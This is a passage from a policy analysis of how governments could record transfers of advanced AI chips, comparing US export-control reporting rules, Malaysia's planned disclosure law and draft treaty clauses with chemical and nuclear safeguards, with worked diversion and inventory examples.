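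NAC also requires a written purchase order. This probably saves BIS from reading notices about sales that a company only hopes to make. The IAEA's export notice similarly comes after the buyer and seller have concluded their contract.

In April 2024, BIS narrowed the duty to notify by moving shipments to some countries from NAC to a separate exception, Advanced Computing Authorized, which requires no notice. That exception also covers transfers within Macau and the embargoed countries, so a Chinese buyer can apparently resell the graphics cards inside China without anyone notifying BIS.

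NAC still seems to be in force. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists several licence exceptions that BIS abolished in November 2026, and NAC is not among them.

Licences can also depend on shipment records. The January 2026 rule on licensed chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, limits a product's total shipments to China and Macau to half of its shipments to customers in the United States for use there. To check this limit, BIS would need both export records and the seller's figures for domestic deliveries, which American reporting rules on chip exports do not cover.

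### The yearly allowance in the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published its AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. One of its licence exceptions, for "low processing performance", would have let each customer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. That is about 1,700 advanced chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Exporters would have had to notify BIS before shipping.

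A yearly allowance for each customer is hard to enforce without such notices. If three distributors each sell 800 H100s to the same buyer, each sale is within the limit, but the buyer ends up with 2,400 chips. No distributor can see that total in its own records, but an agency notified by all three can add up the sales before the last shipment leaves.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. BIS announced that same month that it was rescinding the rule. It formally did so in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November and confirms that the agency never enforced the old rule. The exception therefore provides no evidence of how many notices exporters would have filed or whether BIS could have kept the totals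 up to date.

### Monthly reports under the November 2026 rule

The November rule also introduced an after-the-fact report, in section 743.10 of the US export regulations. Filing the report is a condition for avoiding one of the rule's new licence requirements.

Companies now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unacceptable, or to transfer chips within these countries. A separate worldwide control requires a licence if the seller knows that the chips are going to a foreign data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or other embargoed countries. Further provisions tighten the checks on factories that make or package advanced chips for other companies.

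The worldwide control can apply even to chips that stay where they are. If a data center in Japan installs American chips and a year later starts renting more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company, it needs permission from BIS for the change of use (The National Law Review, 2026). A register of chip movements would not record that change. Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence to continue.

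The licence requirement for the five countries has an exclusion. It does not apply if the recipient or end user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided that somebody reports the transaction to BIS. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this duty falls on whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips. The report is due by the first business day of the following month. According to The National Law Review, it must include:

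- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parent companies
- the ultimate destination and any additional end users
- the item's detailed classification under US export rules
- the product name and the seller's stock code
- the TPP
- the quantity
- the date of the transaction

The published summaries mention no minimum quantity, so a single covered server seems to be enough to require a report.

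Suppose an American cloud company buys 2,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for its data center in Malaysia, and the exporter ships them on 1 December 2026. The report is due on 4 January, the first business day of the new year. If the chips had shipped on 30 November, the report would have been due the next day. The delay can therefore range from one day to about five weeks, depending on when in the month the chips ship.

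A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so BIS could work out from the report that the company had received about 72 million TPP. If the cloud company later sent 500 of the chips to its own data center in Thailand, it would be the re-exporter and would have to file a report. It probably would not have to report moving chips between two of its own sites in Malaysia, because the US regulations define a transfer within a foreign country as a change of end user or end use.

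Tying the report to the licence exclusion gives companies a strong reason to file. An exporter that fails to report has not met the conditions of the exclusion, so BIS could treat the shipment as an unlicensed export. Under an ordinary reporting duty, the exporter would have broken only the reporting rule.

The same design limits what BIS learns. The monthly reports cover only American-owned users in five countries. For other buyers in those countries, BIS has licence applications, which describe what a company wants to send. Shipments to close allies often need no licence, so BIS may have only the ordinary export filing for them.

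BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so some details may still change. It has also posted instructions for the reports on its website, in *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, and warns that they may change.

### Older US reports with serial numbers

The monthly report does not have to include serial numbers, although BIS already collects them for other goods. BIS's *Part 743* (2026), the March 2026 edition of its reporting rules, requires exporters of certain high-performance computers to listed countries to report each shipment's model and serial numbers, the end user's address and telephone number, the carrier, and the air waybill or bill of lading number. The report is due by the end of the month after the shipment. Companies that export more than 100 thermal imaging cameras to certain countries without an individual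 licence must also report each camera's serial number, if it has one.

An inspector needs serial numbers to know which chips are on site. In the Malaysian example, an inspector visiting the data center in February could count 2,000 B200s but could not tell from the monthly report whether they were the ones that arrived in December. The company might have sold half of them and borrowed replacements for the visit. A waybill number would let customs officers in both countries look up the same consignment.

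Since 2025, another section of Part 743 (743.9) has required manufacturers that make advanced chips for "authorized" designers to report to BIS every quarter. They must give the designer's name, the product names and the quantity sold within 30 days of the end of the quarter. These reports could be the first entry in a register for each batch of chips.

But the manufacturer may leave out sales to authorized designers that are also on a separate list of approved companies. That makes sense for export control, because BIS has already vetted those companies. It would be a serious omission in a register of all chips, since a large company's chips add to the world's stock whether or not BIS trusts the company.

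### Malaysia's rules for chips leaving and entering

Malaysia's trade ministry introduced controls in July 2025 on the export, transit and transshipment of high-performance US-origin AI chips, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb* (2026). Press reports at the time said companies needed a permit and had to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance.

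The 30-day period comes from a catch-all clause in Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act 2010. The clause covers goods that are not on the control list but that the sender knows or suspects someone will misuse, so it is unclear whether a company with no such suspicion must give the notice as well as get a permit. If it must, Malaysia's rule is the closest existing equivalent for chips to the OPCW's 30-day notice.

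These controls cover chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it, but not chips that arrive to stay. On 1 December 2026, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips" (The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*). Because Malaysia had no record of the chips arriving or of those already in the country, its officials could not tell whether the notices they received covered all the chips that left.

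Johari had already said that some companies had rented space in local data centers, imported chips and later re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026).

The government plans to collect the missing information. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that companies applying to build data centers would have to disclose the operators, the locations and how many graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common type of AI chip) they bring in. Data centers would also disclose their electricity use.

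Malaysia has approved 117 data center projects, of which 55 have begun operating, so a duty that covered only new applicants would miss many of the chips already there. Johari seems to intend a broader duty, because he has said the ministry will keep collecting customer information under the new requirements. The government expects to present its data center bill to Parliament in 2027.

Several points that matter for a register remain unsettled. Johari's announcement did not make clear whether operators would have to give chip models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect the sites. Electricity figures are a poor substitute because power use alone does not show how many chips a building contains. It is also unclear whether a data center would have to report chips before or after they arrive.

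However, *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Johari has limited the requirement to GPUs subject to US export controls. Malaysia would have no record of other chips, however powerful, and what its register covers would change whenever the United States revised its rules. An international agreement would need its own definition of a covered chip. Otherwise, one member could remove chips from the register by amending its domestic law.

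The planned duty may also fall on companies that don't have the information. Many data centers offer colocation, where they provide the building, power and cooling and customers bring their own machines. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told reporters that these operators may know little about who ultimately uses the computing power. Most operators also have confidentiality agreements with their customers. Tan recommended a secure reporting channel that would protect commercial information. A government could also put the duty on whoever owns the chips.

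### An American draft that follows each chip's owner

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published a paper in June 2025 that includes a draft regulation requiring reports of AI chip transfers. The previous owner of a chip would have to report the transfer and the chip's serial number by the end of the following month.

Making the previous owner responsible for reporting is practical because the government already has that company in its records and knows whom to ask if a chip goes missing, while it may never have heard of the buyer. The seller also has a reason to report promptly, because the register will show the chip as its own until it does.

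The deadline is the same as the one for high-performance computers in Part 743, and looser than the one for the new monthly reports. If a company sold 1,000 chips on 1 December, it could wait until 31 January to report them. By then the chips could have passed through two or three more companies. Investigators could later use the serial numbers to reconstruct the chain, but only if every seller in it had reported. Because only the seller would have to report each sale, the government would also have no second report to check against the first.

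### Bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was somewhere other than its authorized location, or that somebody had diverted it to another user or tampered with it. The bill would also require chips to have some means of verifying their location.

Like the special report that governments owe the IAEA when they believe they have lost nuclear material, this duty arises from an event rather than a monthly deadline. Such reports can reach an agency quickly, but a company that never checks on its chips will have little to report. The location requirement would make it harder for an exporter to remain ignorant.

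The AI OVERWATCH Act, introduced in December 2025, would require officials to notify committees of Congress before they approve licences to sell advanced chips to China and certain other countries. This would give Congress time to object. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in January 2026.

Congress already receives similar notices about weapons. BIS's rules require it to notify Congress before licensing exports of certain major defense equipment if the contract includes at least $14 million of that equipment, or $25 million for a group of favored countries. Legislators learn from such a notice what officials plan to approve, but not whether the goods later left or where they went.

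### Transfer clauses in treaty proposals

Treaty proposals such as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would have manufacturers report to an international body instead of to one government.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would require all but small groups of AI chips to be kept in monitored facilities. This would make transfers easier to check, because inspectors could confirm that chips had left one monitored facility and arrived at another. A sale to an unmonitored buyer would be a violation even if the seller reported it.

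Treaty drafters could take many of the practical details from national rules. For instance, they could combine the contents of the monthly BIS report with the serial and waybill numbers from the older rule for high-performance computers. A treaty would still need to require recipients to report, because neither US rule requires a separate report from them.

### One government at the receiving end

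The main rules that governments have adopted or announced for AI chips compare as follows:

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | What | When | Above what size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notified Advanced Computing (apparently in force) | Exporter | BIS | Planned shipment to an embargoed destination, or to a company based in one | 25 days before, followed by BIS's reply | No quantity threshold, but only chips below a TPP limit |
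| Low-performance exception (never enforced, now rescinded) | Exporter | BIS | Planned shipment under the yearly allowance | Before shipment | Any shipment within 26.9 million TPP per customer per year |
| Section 743.10 (in force) | Exporter, re-exporter or transferor | BIS | Parties and parents, destination, product, TPP, quantity, date | First business day of the next month | No stated minimum |
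| Section 743.9 (March 2026 edition) | Chip manufacturer | BIS | Designer, products, quantity sold | Within 30 days of the end of the quarter | No stated minimum |
| Malaysia's 2025 controls (in force) | Company sending chips out of or through Malaysia | Malaysian authorities | Planned movement of high-performance US-origin chips | Reportedly 30 days before | No stated minimum quantity |
| Malaysia's planned disclosure law | Data center operators and applicants | Malaysian government | Operator, location, electricity use, number of GPUs imported | Not yet settled | Only GPUs under US export controls |

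Each of these notices goes to a single government rather than an international body, so the United States and Malaysia hold different parts of the record. In December, Malaysia asked the United States for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's chips, to create its own records and watch for later shipments abroad. A few weeks earlier, Johari had said that American officials who wanted confirmation could "always check with the government" in Malaysia.

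The monthly reports to BIS should answer part of Malaysia's question, because they name American-owned companies that receive chips there. But the rule's published summaries do not mention sharing the reports with the countries concerned.

The United States already shares figures on conventional weapons. BIS takes them from the electronic filings that exporters make anyway, so companies need not file a second report. Governments send yearly figures to a United Nations arms register. Those in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate export controls and that does not include China, also exchange information every six months on weapons they have delivered to non-members. If governments shared information on chip exports in the same way, Malaysia would not have to ask the US government who was importing the chips, but nobody would gain a right to inspect a data center.

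## What does notice before a transfer achieve that a report afterwards does not?

The newest US rule on AI chips relies on a report after each shipment, while the chemical and nuclear rules also require notice beforehand. Giving notice takes companies time and discloses their plans, but it lets an authority act before the goods leave a known location.

### What only an advance notice allows

Inspectors can check a consignment before it leaves only if they know where and when the seller will pack it. If a government never announces a nuclear export, IAEA inspectors don't get the packing address or the right of entry that a notice would give them.

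At a chip seller's warehouse, inspectors could switch on a sample of the servers, read the serial numbers electronically and seal the crates. Staff at the receiving data center could then check the seals instead of repeating every test. Some exporters already face testing before shipment. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* made third-party testing in the United States a condition for case-by-case review of exports of H200-class chips to China. This is a license condition rather than a notification requirement, but it suggests that sellers can fit a check into their schedules.

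The waiting period also gives governments time to object. Officials can use a notice to refuse a licence, alert customs or ask the seller to wait, although the notice itself gives them no power to veto the transfer. Once the chips have gone, governments must rely on recovery and punishment. In its November 2026 rule, BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new licence requirements, and it may blacklist foreign companies that take part.

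The same rule puts pressure on suppliers before they ship. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier must find out how a foreign data center screens its own customers. If the data center refuses to explain, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the problem before going ahead. A chip agreement could treat an unanswered notice similarly, by requiring the seller to keep the chips until the named recipient confirms that it expects them.

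That confirmation would catch a seller who falsely names a reputable customer as the buyer. The authority forwards the notice, the data center replies that it ordered nothing, and the chips are still in the seller's warehouse. Advance notice also helps an honest recipient, whose staff can prepare to count the delivery and will see if it doesn't arrive.

Advance notice also makes it easier to act on a shipment found by chance. Suppose police stop a truck carrying 500 AI chips on 3 July. Under the CNAS draft, the owner has until 31 August to report a July transfer, so it can tell the police, perhaps truthfully, that it will report this one by then. If the law required notice beforehand, the police could check the register and, if they found no notice, treat the shipment as a violation that day. They would need access to the register at any hour, including for checks on behalf of foreign governments.

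### What a report afterwards does better

Thirty days before a shipment, the seller may not know which chips it will send, because workers may still be assembling the servers. The IAEA's export notice can likewise omit the quantity, which the inventory change report later supplies.

Inspectors can also audit a report. The IAEA's model agreement requires governments to base their reports on plant records, which must be kept for at least five years, and inspectors may check the reports against those records. Advance notice gives inspectors less to check because it describes only a plan. If a company announces a shipment of 1,000 chips and ships none, the notice may still have been honest when the company sent it.

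For these reasons, a chip register should take its totals from reports. If the authority added 1,000 chips to a data center's account when it received the notice, and the seller then delivered 940 in two lots, the account would be wrong until somebody corrected it. The IAEA uses inventory change reports to calculate the stock that should be in each material balance area, and sends the government a statement twice a year.

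Reports have this advantage only if they record where the chips physically went, which sales figures may not show. *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, an article from the news aggregator HeadTopics, gives 2025 figures in which Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's chip sales revenue but only 1% of the chips' use. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the vast majority of advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country.

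### How long can a transfer go unreported?

When companies or governments report periodically, the longest legal delay depends on the length of the period and the time they have to file once it ends:

longest delay = days in the period − 1 + days allowed for filing

Governments have 90 days after the end of each year to file their Schedule 1 declarations, so in the worst case, a transfer on 1 January can go undeclared for 364 + 90 = 454 days, or about 15 months.

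| Rule | Worst case | Longest delay after the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 notice to the OPCW | Notice on the last permitted day | None: at least 30 days' warning |
| Export notice to the IAEA, for larger shipments | Notice on the last normal day | None: at least two weeks' warning before packing |
| Monthly report to BIS (section 743.10) | Transfer on 1 December 2026, report on 4 January 2027 | 34 days |
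| Nuclear inventory change report | Transfer on 1 July, report on 30 August | 60 days |
| CNAS draft | Transfer on 1 July, report on 31 August | 61 days |
| Quarterly report of Annex II nuclear equipment | Export on 1 July, report on 29 November | 151 days |
| Schedule 1 annual declaration | Transfer on 1 January, declaration on 31 March of the next year | 454 days |

These figures apply when everyone files on time. A sender can leave a transfer unreported for that long without breaking the rule, so the owner of the truck can say that the report is not due yet.

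The delay is much shorter for a transfer at the end of a reporting period. BIS may hear of a chip shipment the next day, but the OPCW may still wait 90 days for a declaration. Long reporting periods cause most of the delay. Some exporters report to BIS only twice a year on goods covered by the Wassenaar Arrangement, so a shipment at the start of a period is about six months old before the time allowed for filing begins.

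The IAEA's model agreement sets the goal of "timely detection" of diversion, and what counts as timely depends on what someone can do with the goods before they are found. Unlike natural uranium, a diverted chip needs no further processing and is usable as soon as someone plugs it in. But its owner gains computing power gradually, and officials who find the chip can prevent further use. Finding diverted chips quickly therefore limits the harm considerably. If 1,000 diverted chips run for 454 days, they do about as much computing as 13,000 chips in five weeks.

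### A thousand chips diverted on day 5

Suppose a seller packs 1,000 accelerators and sends them to a declared data center in another country on 1 June 2027 (day 0). They should arrive on day 10, but on day 5 the haulier takes them to an undeclared warehouse. The seller and the data center are honest. The table shows how each rule would apply if it covered this shipment.

| Rule | What the authority learns, and when | What else would expose the diversion |
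|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 notice and annual declaration | Day −30: both governments expect a transfer. Day 303: the sender's government has declared it, but the recipient's has not | A receipt notice, without which the mismatch may take ten months to appear |
| Nuclear notice and inventory change reports | Day −14: the planned shipment and expected arrival. Day 59: a shipment with no matching receipt | An enquiry when the chips fail to arrive, or an immediate report of the loss |
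| Section 743.10 | Day 30: the seller shipped 1,000 chips to the data center | A receipt notice or an inspection |
| CNAS draft | Day 60: the same, with serial numbers | A receipt notice or an inspection, with a serial-number check to identify any chips that turn up elsewhere |
| Annex II reports | Day 89: the quantity and intended place of use | A request to the importing government, which could take until day 149 to answer |

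The data center would almost certainly call the seller on day 10 or soon after, since it has ordered 1,000 expensive chips and received none. In this version of the example, the theft is easy to detect, but it is harder to make sure that the authority hears about it. Under the two American designs, neither company has to send a receipt notice, so the authority's records could list the chips as being in the data center until somebody visits.

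A simple receipt rule would fix this. If the data center had to confirm delivery, or report that the chips had not arrived, within three days of the expected date, the authority would know by day 13, eight days after the diversion. If the seller had filed the serial numbers when the chips left, customs officers could start looking for those particular chips.

This works even if the first notice comes after departure. If the seller reported the shipment and its expected arrival date on day 1, the authority would have the same chance of discovering the loss on day 13. Advance notice has a clearer advantage when the seller is dishonest.

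### When the sender lies

Now suppose the seller plans the diversion and names a data center that has ordered nothing. If both sides must give 30 days' notice, the authority receives the seller's notice but none from the data center, so it can investigate before the chips leave. Under the nuclear rule, the importing government may wait to give notice until it takes responsibility for the goods, so the IAEA would have to ask it before then. Under section 743.10 or the CNAS draft, the seller would file its false report on day 30 or day 60, and the data center would not have to file anything that contradicted it.

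A more careful seller could deliver 1,000 dummy machines with convincing serial-number labels, as in the alleged Super Micro scheme. The data center might confirm the delivery in good faith, and the labels could even pass a check. To detect the substitution, inspectors would have to switch on the machines and read the serial numbers from the chips. If they did this at packing, they would also need to seal the crates so that nobody could swap the contents in transit.

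The seller could also file nothing. There would then be no report to match, before or after the transfer, and the best evidence would be the seller's own stock. If the manufacturer has reported delivering 1,000 chips to the seller, the seller must be able to show them to an inspector or explain where they went. If police happened to find the shipment on day 5, they could treat it as a violation under an advance notice rule, but the seller would still have 25 days to report it under section 743.10 and 55 days under the CNAS draft.

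### When the customer diverts

Suppose instead that the seller is honest and the chips arrive early, on day 3. The data center confirms the delivery, then secretly sends all 1,000 chips to another company on day 5. Every notice and report about the original shipment is true, and the seals were intact on arrival. The diversion is a new transfer, and the data center is the dishonest sender.

An inspector would have to count the data center's chips to discover that any were missing. Under the nuclear rules, a plant periodically measures the material it holds, and the government reports the result to the IAEA within 30 days. The report includes any "material unaccounted for", the difference between the stock in the books and the stock on site. Here, the books would show 1,000 chips and the inspector would find none. If the operator had borrowed other chips to pass the count, a check of serial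 numbers would expose them.

How soon inspectors could discover that chips are gone depends on how often they visit. The IAEA's model agreement allows no more than one routine inspection a year at sites that hold or process five effective kilograms of nuclear material or less. If a chip agreement had the same limit, a data center that sent its chips away the day after an inspection might not have another for nearly a year. Unannounced visits at irregular intervals would make such a transfer riskier for the data center.

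The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, suggests how slowly governments can act on suspicions about a customer. Singapore began investigating the company in February 2025, and it underwent an on-site check of shipped goods in June 2025, according to HeadTopics. The United States did not blacklist it until November 2026, as HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed* reports. Megaspeed's diversion of chips to China remains an allegation. If it is true, blacklisting the company blocks future shipments but does not recover the diverted chips.

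A customer can also divert computing power by renting the chips to a prohibited user, which the November rule treats as a transfer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that the restriction applies to whoever has the chips, even a company that was not involved in the original export. Katten adds that suppliers shipping without a licence must warn recipients of this requirement in writing, which makes it harder for a customer to claim not to have known about it. A chip agreement would need a similar definition of a transfer to require notice of such rentals. Inspectors would also need evidence of who was using the chips, as well as where they were.

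### Delays and changes of plan

A 30-day notice requirement need not delay a large new order, because the seller can give notice while the factory is still making the chips. The wait matters more for goods already in stock, such as replacements for broken hardware. If a faulty part stops a cluster from working, the operator may need a new one the next day.

A class notice could cover these cases. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on production are a partial precedent. According to the treaty text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, governments must declare what their Schedule 1 facilities expect to make, at least 90 days before the year begins, and later declare what those facilities made. A data center could announce that it expects up to 300 replacement chips from a named depot over the coming year, then report each delivery when it arrives. It would also have to return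 or destroy one broken chip for each replacement, because otherwise it could use the allowance to increase its total number of chips.

For emergencies nobody foresaw, the seller could give notice at the time of shipment, as the chemical rules now allow for tiny medical consignments of saxitoxin. The agreement would need to cap the number of chips each site could receive this way. Otherwise, a dishonest buyer could split an order of 1,000 chips into 100 urgent deliveries of ten.

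Companies also risk a change in the rules while they wait. BIS put its November restrictions into force three days after announcing them. According to Katten, shipments already on their way could still proceed without a licence if they arrived within 30 days. Chips held in a warehouse until a notice period expired would not have qualified. An agreement could protect announced shipments from later rule changes, though sellers might then rush to file notices whenever they expected new restrictions.

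Cancelled orders create false alarms if nobody reports the cancellation. Suppose the authority receives 1,000 notices, of which 50 are for sales that were later cancelled without its knowledge and one is for a shipment that was diverted. It would then have 51 missing deliveries to investigate. If sellers had to report cancellations and forgot in only five cases, it would have six.

A seller could ship the chips and then cancel the notice to explain why nobody received them. But if the sale was really cancelled, the chips should still be in the seller's stock, so inspectors could check a sample of cancellations by visiting the warehouse and looking for the serial numbers.

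### Secrets and theft

A notice that 50,000 chips are going to a new data center reveals a company's expansion plans to anyone who sees it. A report after the transfer contains much of the same information, but it is less useful to rivals once the site is running. Governments may worry about these notices even more than companies do, because the notices would show how quickly a country was adding computing power.

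The nuclear rules require the IAEA to protect commercial secrets and forbid it from passing what it learns to other states, organizations or individuals. It can give specific details to its Board of Governors and to staff who need them, and it may publish summaries only if the Board decides to and the states directly concerned agree. The agency still has to tell both governments when a shipment has no matching receipt, but those governments should already know about the sale.

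Confidentiality rules do not stop hackers or corrupt officials. Hauliers and insurers already know when valuable cargo will travel, but each knows about only some of the shipments. A central register of planned transfers would be much more useful to thieves, because it would show where the largest loads were and when they would be on the road. The IAEA's figures on stolen radioactive material show that thieves have taken advantage of transport before.

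The register can leave out some of what a thief needs. Inspectors must know where and when the seller will pack the chips, but they rarely need the truck's route. The seller could give an approximate departure date in the notice and send the exact time later to the few officials involved. Once the chips arrive, a report on the journey is of little use to a hijacker, but the register would still need protection because it would show where the chips are kept.

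For especially sensitive shipments, the seller could send a cryptographic fingerprint of the notice instead of the notice. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a document, and it changes if the document does. If police stopped the truck, the driver could show them the full notice, and they could confirm that the seller had registered it in time. The authority could spot unannounced shipments without holding a list of routes. But it could not inspect the chips before departure, because it would not know where they were. This method would therefore suit transfers between sites that inspectors can already visit.

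### Using both a notice and a report

In both the chemical and nuclear regimes, the authority receives advance notice of a planned transfer and a later report of what was actually transferred, so it can compare the two. If a seller announces 1,000 chips and later reports 800, the authority knows that 200 need an explanation. With only the report, it would have no reason to question the shipment of 800.

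Combining advance notice with a later report would work better for chips if a receipt notice were also required within days of the expected arrival, and if each transfer's advance notice, receipt notice and report shared a single reference number.

Companies might be able to combine some advance notices with their reports. Under the IAEA's model agreement, governments attach notes on a plant's anticipated operations to their inventory change reports. A chip company could similarly file one monthly return listing the past month's transfers and those planned for the next month. This would give little warning of shipments at the start of the month, so the largest shipments would still need their own notice.

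The case for advance notice is weaker when chips move between two sites that inspectors can visit. If the seller reports the departure the same day and the recipient confirms the arrival within three days of the expected date, the authority gets accurate records and quickly learns if a shipment is missing. An inspector who misses the chips at the first site can count them at the second.

Inspectors may be unable to inspect chips once they leave for a country outside the agreement, and any government that wants to stop the sale has to act before then. Two weeks' notice, as in the nuclear rules, would probably be enough to arrange an inspection, but governments that may want to object could need the 30 days that the chemical treaty allows.

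## How should moves between data centers in one country be recorded?

If a company trucks 2,000 chips from Texas to Ohio, rules on international transfers do not cover the move, but an inspector who later visits the Texas site will find 2,000 fewer chips than before. Nuclear safeguards handle domestic moves by keeping an account for each site and checking it against a physical count, usually about once a year.

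### The account for each nuclear site

Each account covers one material balance area, a zone whose stock and flows the operator can measure. Most facilities are a single area, according to the IAEA. Governments report material that crosses the area's boundary, but not material that moves within it.

Within an area, operators take measurements at key measurement points. A reactor typically has three for stock (the fresh fuel store, the core and the spent fuel store) and three for flow (arrivals, departures and the discharge of used fuel from the core). The IAEA gets no report when fuel moves from one point to another, but operators typically keep a separate balance for each part of the site because it helps them work out where a loss occurred.

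A large fuel factory may need several areas. It might put finished fuel assemblies, which an inspector can simply count, in a different area from the pellets that go into them, so that errors in weighing the pellets don't affect the account for finished fuel.

The book inventory is the last physical count plus all increases since then, minus all decreases. Comparing it with a new count gives the material unaccounted for:

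material unaccounted for = book inventory − physical inventory

Increases include imports, receipts from other areas, and plutonium that forms in a reactor. Decreases include exports, shipments to other areas, uranium that a reactor uses up, and losses through accident or theft.

Before comparing the books with the count, the operator adjusts them for any shipper/receiver difference, which is the sender's figure minus the recipient's. In an example from the IAEA, an area starts with 100 kilograms and records a delivery at the sender's figure of 50. The shipper/receiver difference is −2, so the recipient measured 52. The adjusted book inventory is 150 − (−2) = 152 kilograms. The count also finds 152, so no material is unaccounted for.

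At plants that process nuclear material in bulk, the amount in the books rarely matches the physical count exactly, because measurements are imprecise and some material stays in the pipes. Over several years, the difference should vary around zero. At one plant that processed highly enriched uranium, the books kept showing more material than the count. The IAEA, the national authority and the operator investigated together and found that a major cause was waste whose uranium content the plant had not recorded.

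### Why a later report is usually enough

INFCIRC/153 treats a move between two areas in the same country as an ordinary change to both accounts. The government includes it in the inventory change reports for those areas, which are due within 30 days after the end of the month. After each physical count, the government has 30 days to send a material balance report and a physical inventory listing of every batch the staff found. The paragraphs on advance notice in INFCIRC/153 apply only to international transfers.

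The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) replaced the 2005 rules in July 2025 (European Commission, 2025) and keeps Euratom's tighter 15-day deadline for reporting changes. Operators must send a report carrying over the previous stock even if nothing has changed, so the authority can distinguish a site with no changes from one that forgot to report. Operators normally count their stock every calendar year, with no more than 14 months between counts.

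Safeguards authorities can wait for these reports, without advance notice of each delivery, partly because they already know both sites. The IAEA expects detailed design information on a new facility at least 180 days before nuclear material arrives, and Euratom requires it 200 days before. A domestic shipment therefore normally goes to a site whose design inspectors have already examined.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also has looser rules for domestic shipments, which need no 30-day notice. According to treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists, the annual declaration for a Schedule 1 facility must list what the facility received from or shipped to other facilities in the country, with the quantity, recipient and purpose of each shipment. As with transfers abroad, the declaration may come about 15 months after the shipment. If the recipient is a small laboratory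 exempt from declarations, only the sender will declare the shipment.

A yearly list of shipments may be enough for chemicals because a domestic shipment does not change a country's total stock, which the treaty limits. An agreement that only capped each country's total computing power could have similarly loose rules for domestic moves. But if inspectors need to know which buildings to visit, a yearly list would come too late.

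### Two data centers over one quarter

Suppose a company runs two monitored data centers, A and B, under a chip agreement that copies the nuclear accounting rules but requires a count every quarter. In the first quarter of 2027, the company buys 3,000 accelerators for A and later moves 2,000 from A to B. Some chips fail at both sites, and the company destroys them and records their serial numbers.

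| | A | B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical count, start of 1 January | 10,000 | 4,000 | 14,000 |
| Purchase, 15 January | +3,000 | 0 | +3,000 |
| Transfer from A to B, 10 February | −2,000 | +2,000 | 0 |
| Failed chips destroyed | −60 | −25 | −85 |
| Book inventory, 31 March | 10,940 | 5,975 | 16,915 |
| Physical count, 31 March | 10,940 | 5,935 | 16,875 |
| Unaccounted for | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The purchase report is due by 2 March, the transfer reports by 30 March, and the results of the count by 30 April. The authority might therefore learn 79 days after the transfer that 40 chips are missing. If the sites counted only once a year, it could take much longer.

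The table does not show whether the 40 chips disappeared on the road or inside B, because B accepted A's figure of 2,000 on delivery and installed the servers without checking. If B had counted the chips and found 1,960, it would have recorded a shipper/receiver difference of 40. Its adjusted book inventory would have been 5,935, and the last row would have shown zero.

The same 40 chips would still be missing, however. Nuclear accountants can accept a small difference between the shipper's and receiver's measurements because two plants may weigh the same uranium and get different results, even when both report honestly. Chips can be counted exactly, so any difference should stay open in the register as an unsolved case until somebody finds the chips or establishes what happened to them.

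Serial numbers make the search much easier. Suppose each server holds eight chips, and the missing numbers belong to five servers. Three of those servers were at B before the transfer. B's staff sent them to a repair depot on 30 March but recorded the shipment on 2 April. Once they correct the date, B's book inventory falls by 24 to 5,951, and 16 chips remain unaccounted for.

The other two servers were on A's packing list. Euratom requires carriers to accept and hand over nuclear material only against a signed and dated receipt. If the chip agreement had a similar rule, investigators could compare the carrier's receipts from A and B. If both list the two servers, investigators should search B. If only the receipt from A lists them, they went missing on the road, and the company should report the loss at once.

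Sixteen chips are about 0.1% of the company's stock, and a single loss of that size would hardly matter. But if 500 data centers each lost 16 chips a quarter, 32,000 would disappear in a year. The authority should therefore add up each operator's losses over time, as the IAEA does with nuclear material, and look for sites where chips are repeatedly missing.

The agreement would also need to specify the order of subtraction. The IAEA subtracts the physical inventory from the book inventory, so B's shortage is +40. Euratom defines material unaccounted for as the difference between the physical inventory and the book inventory, which read literally gives −40. If a database combined the two kinds of figures without converting them, a real shortage at one site could cancel out a real shortage at another.

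### Building, campus or operator?

The "Both" column in the table shows what the register would contain if it treated the whole company as one area. The transfer on 10 February would not be recorded. The authority would see that 40 chips were missing, but not from which site, and it would not know that B's stock had grown by almost half. If the company had 20 data centers, inspectors would not know which ones to visit.

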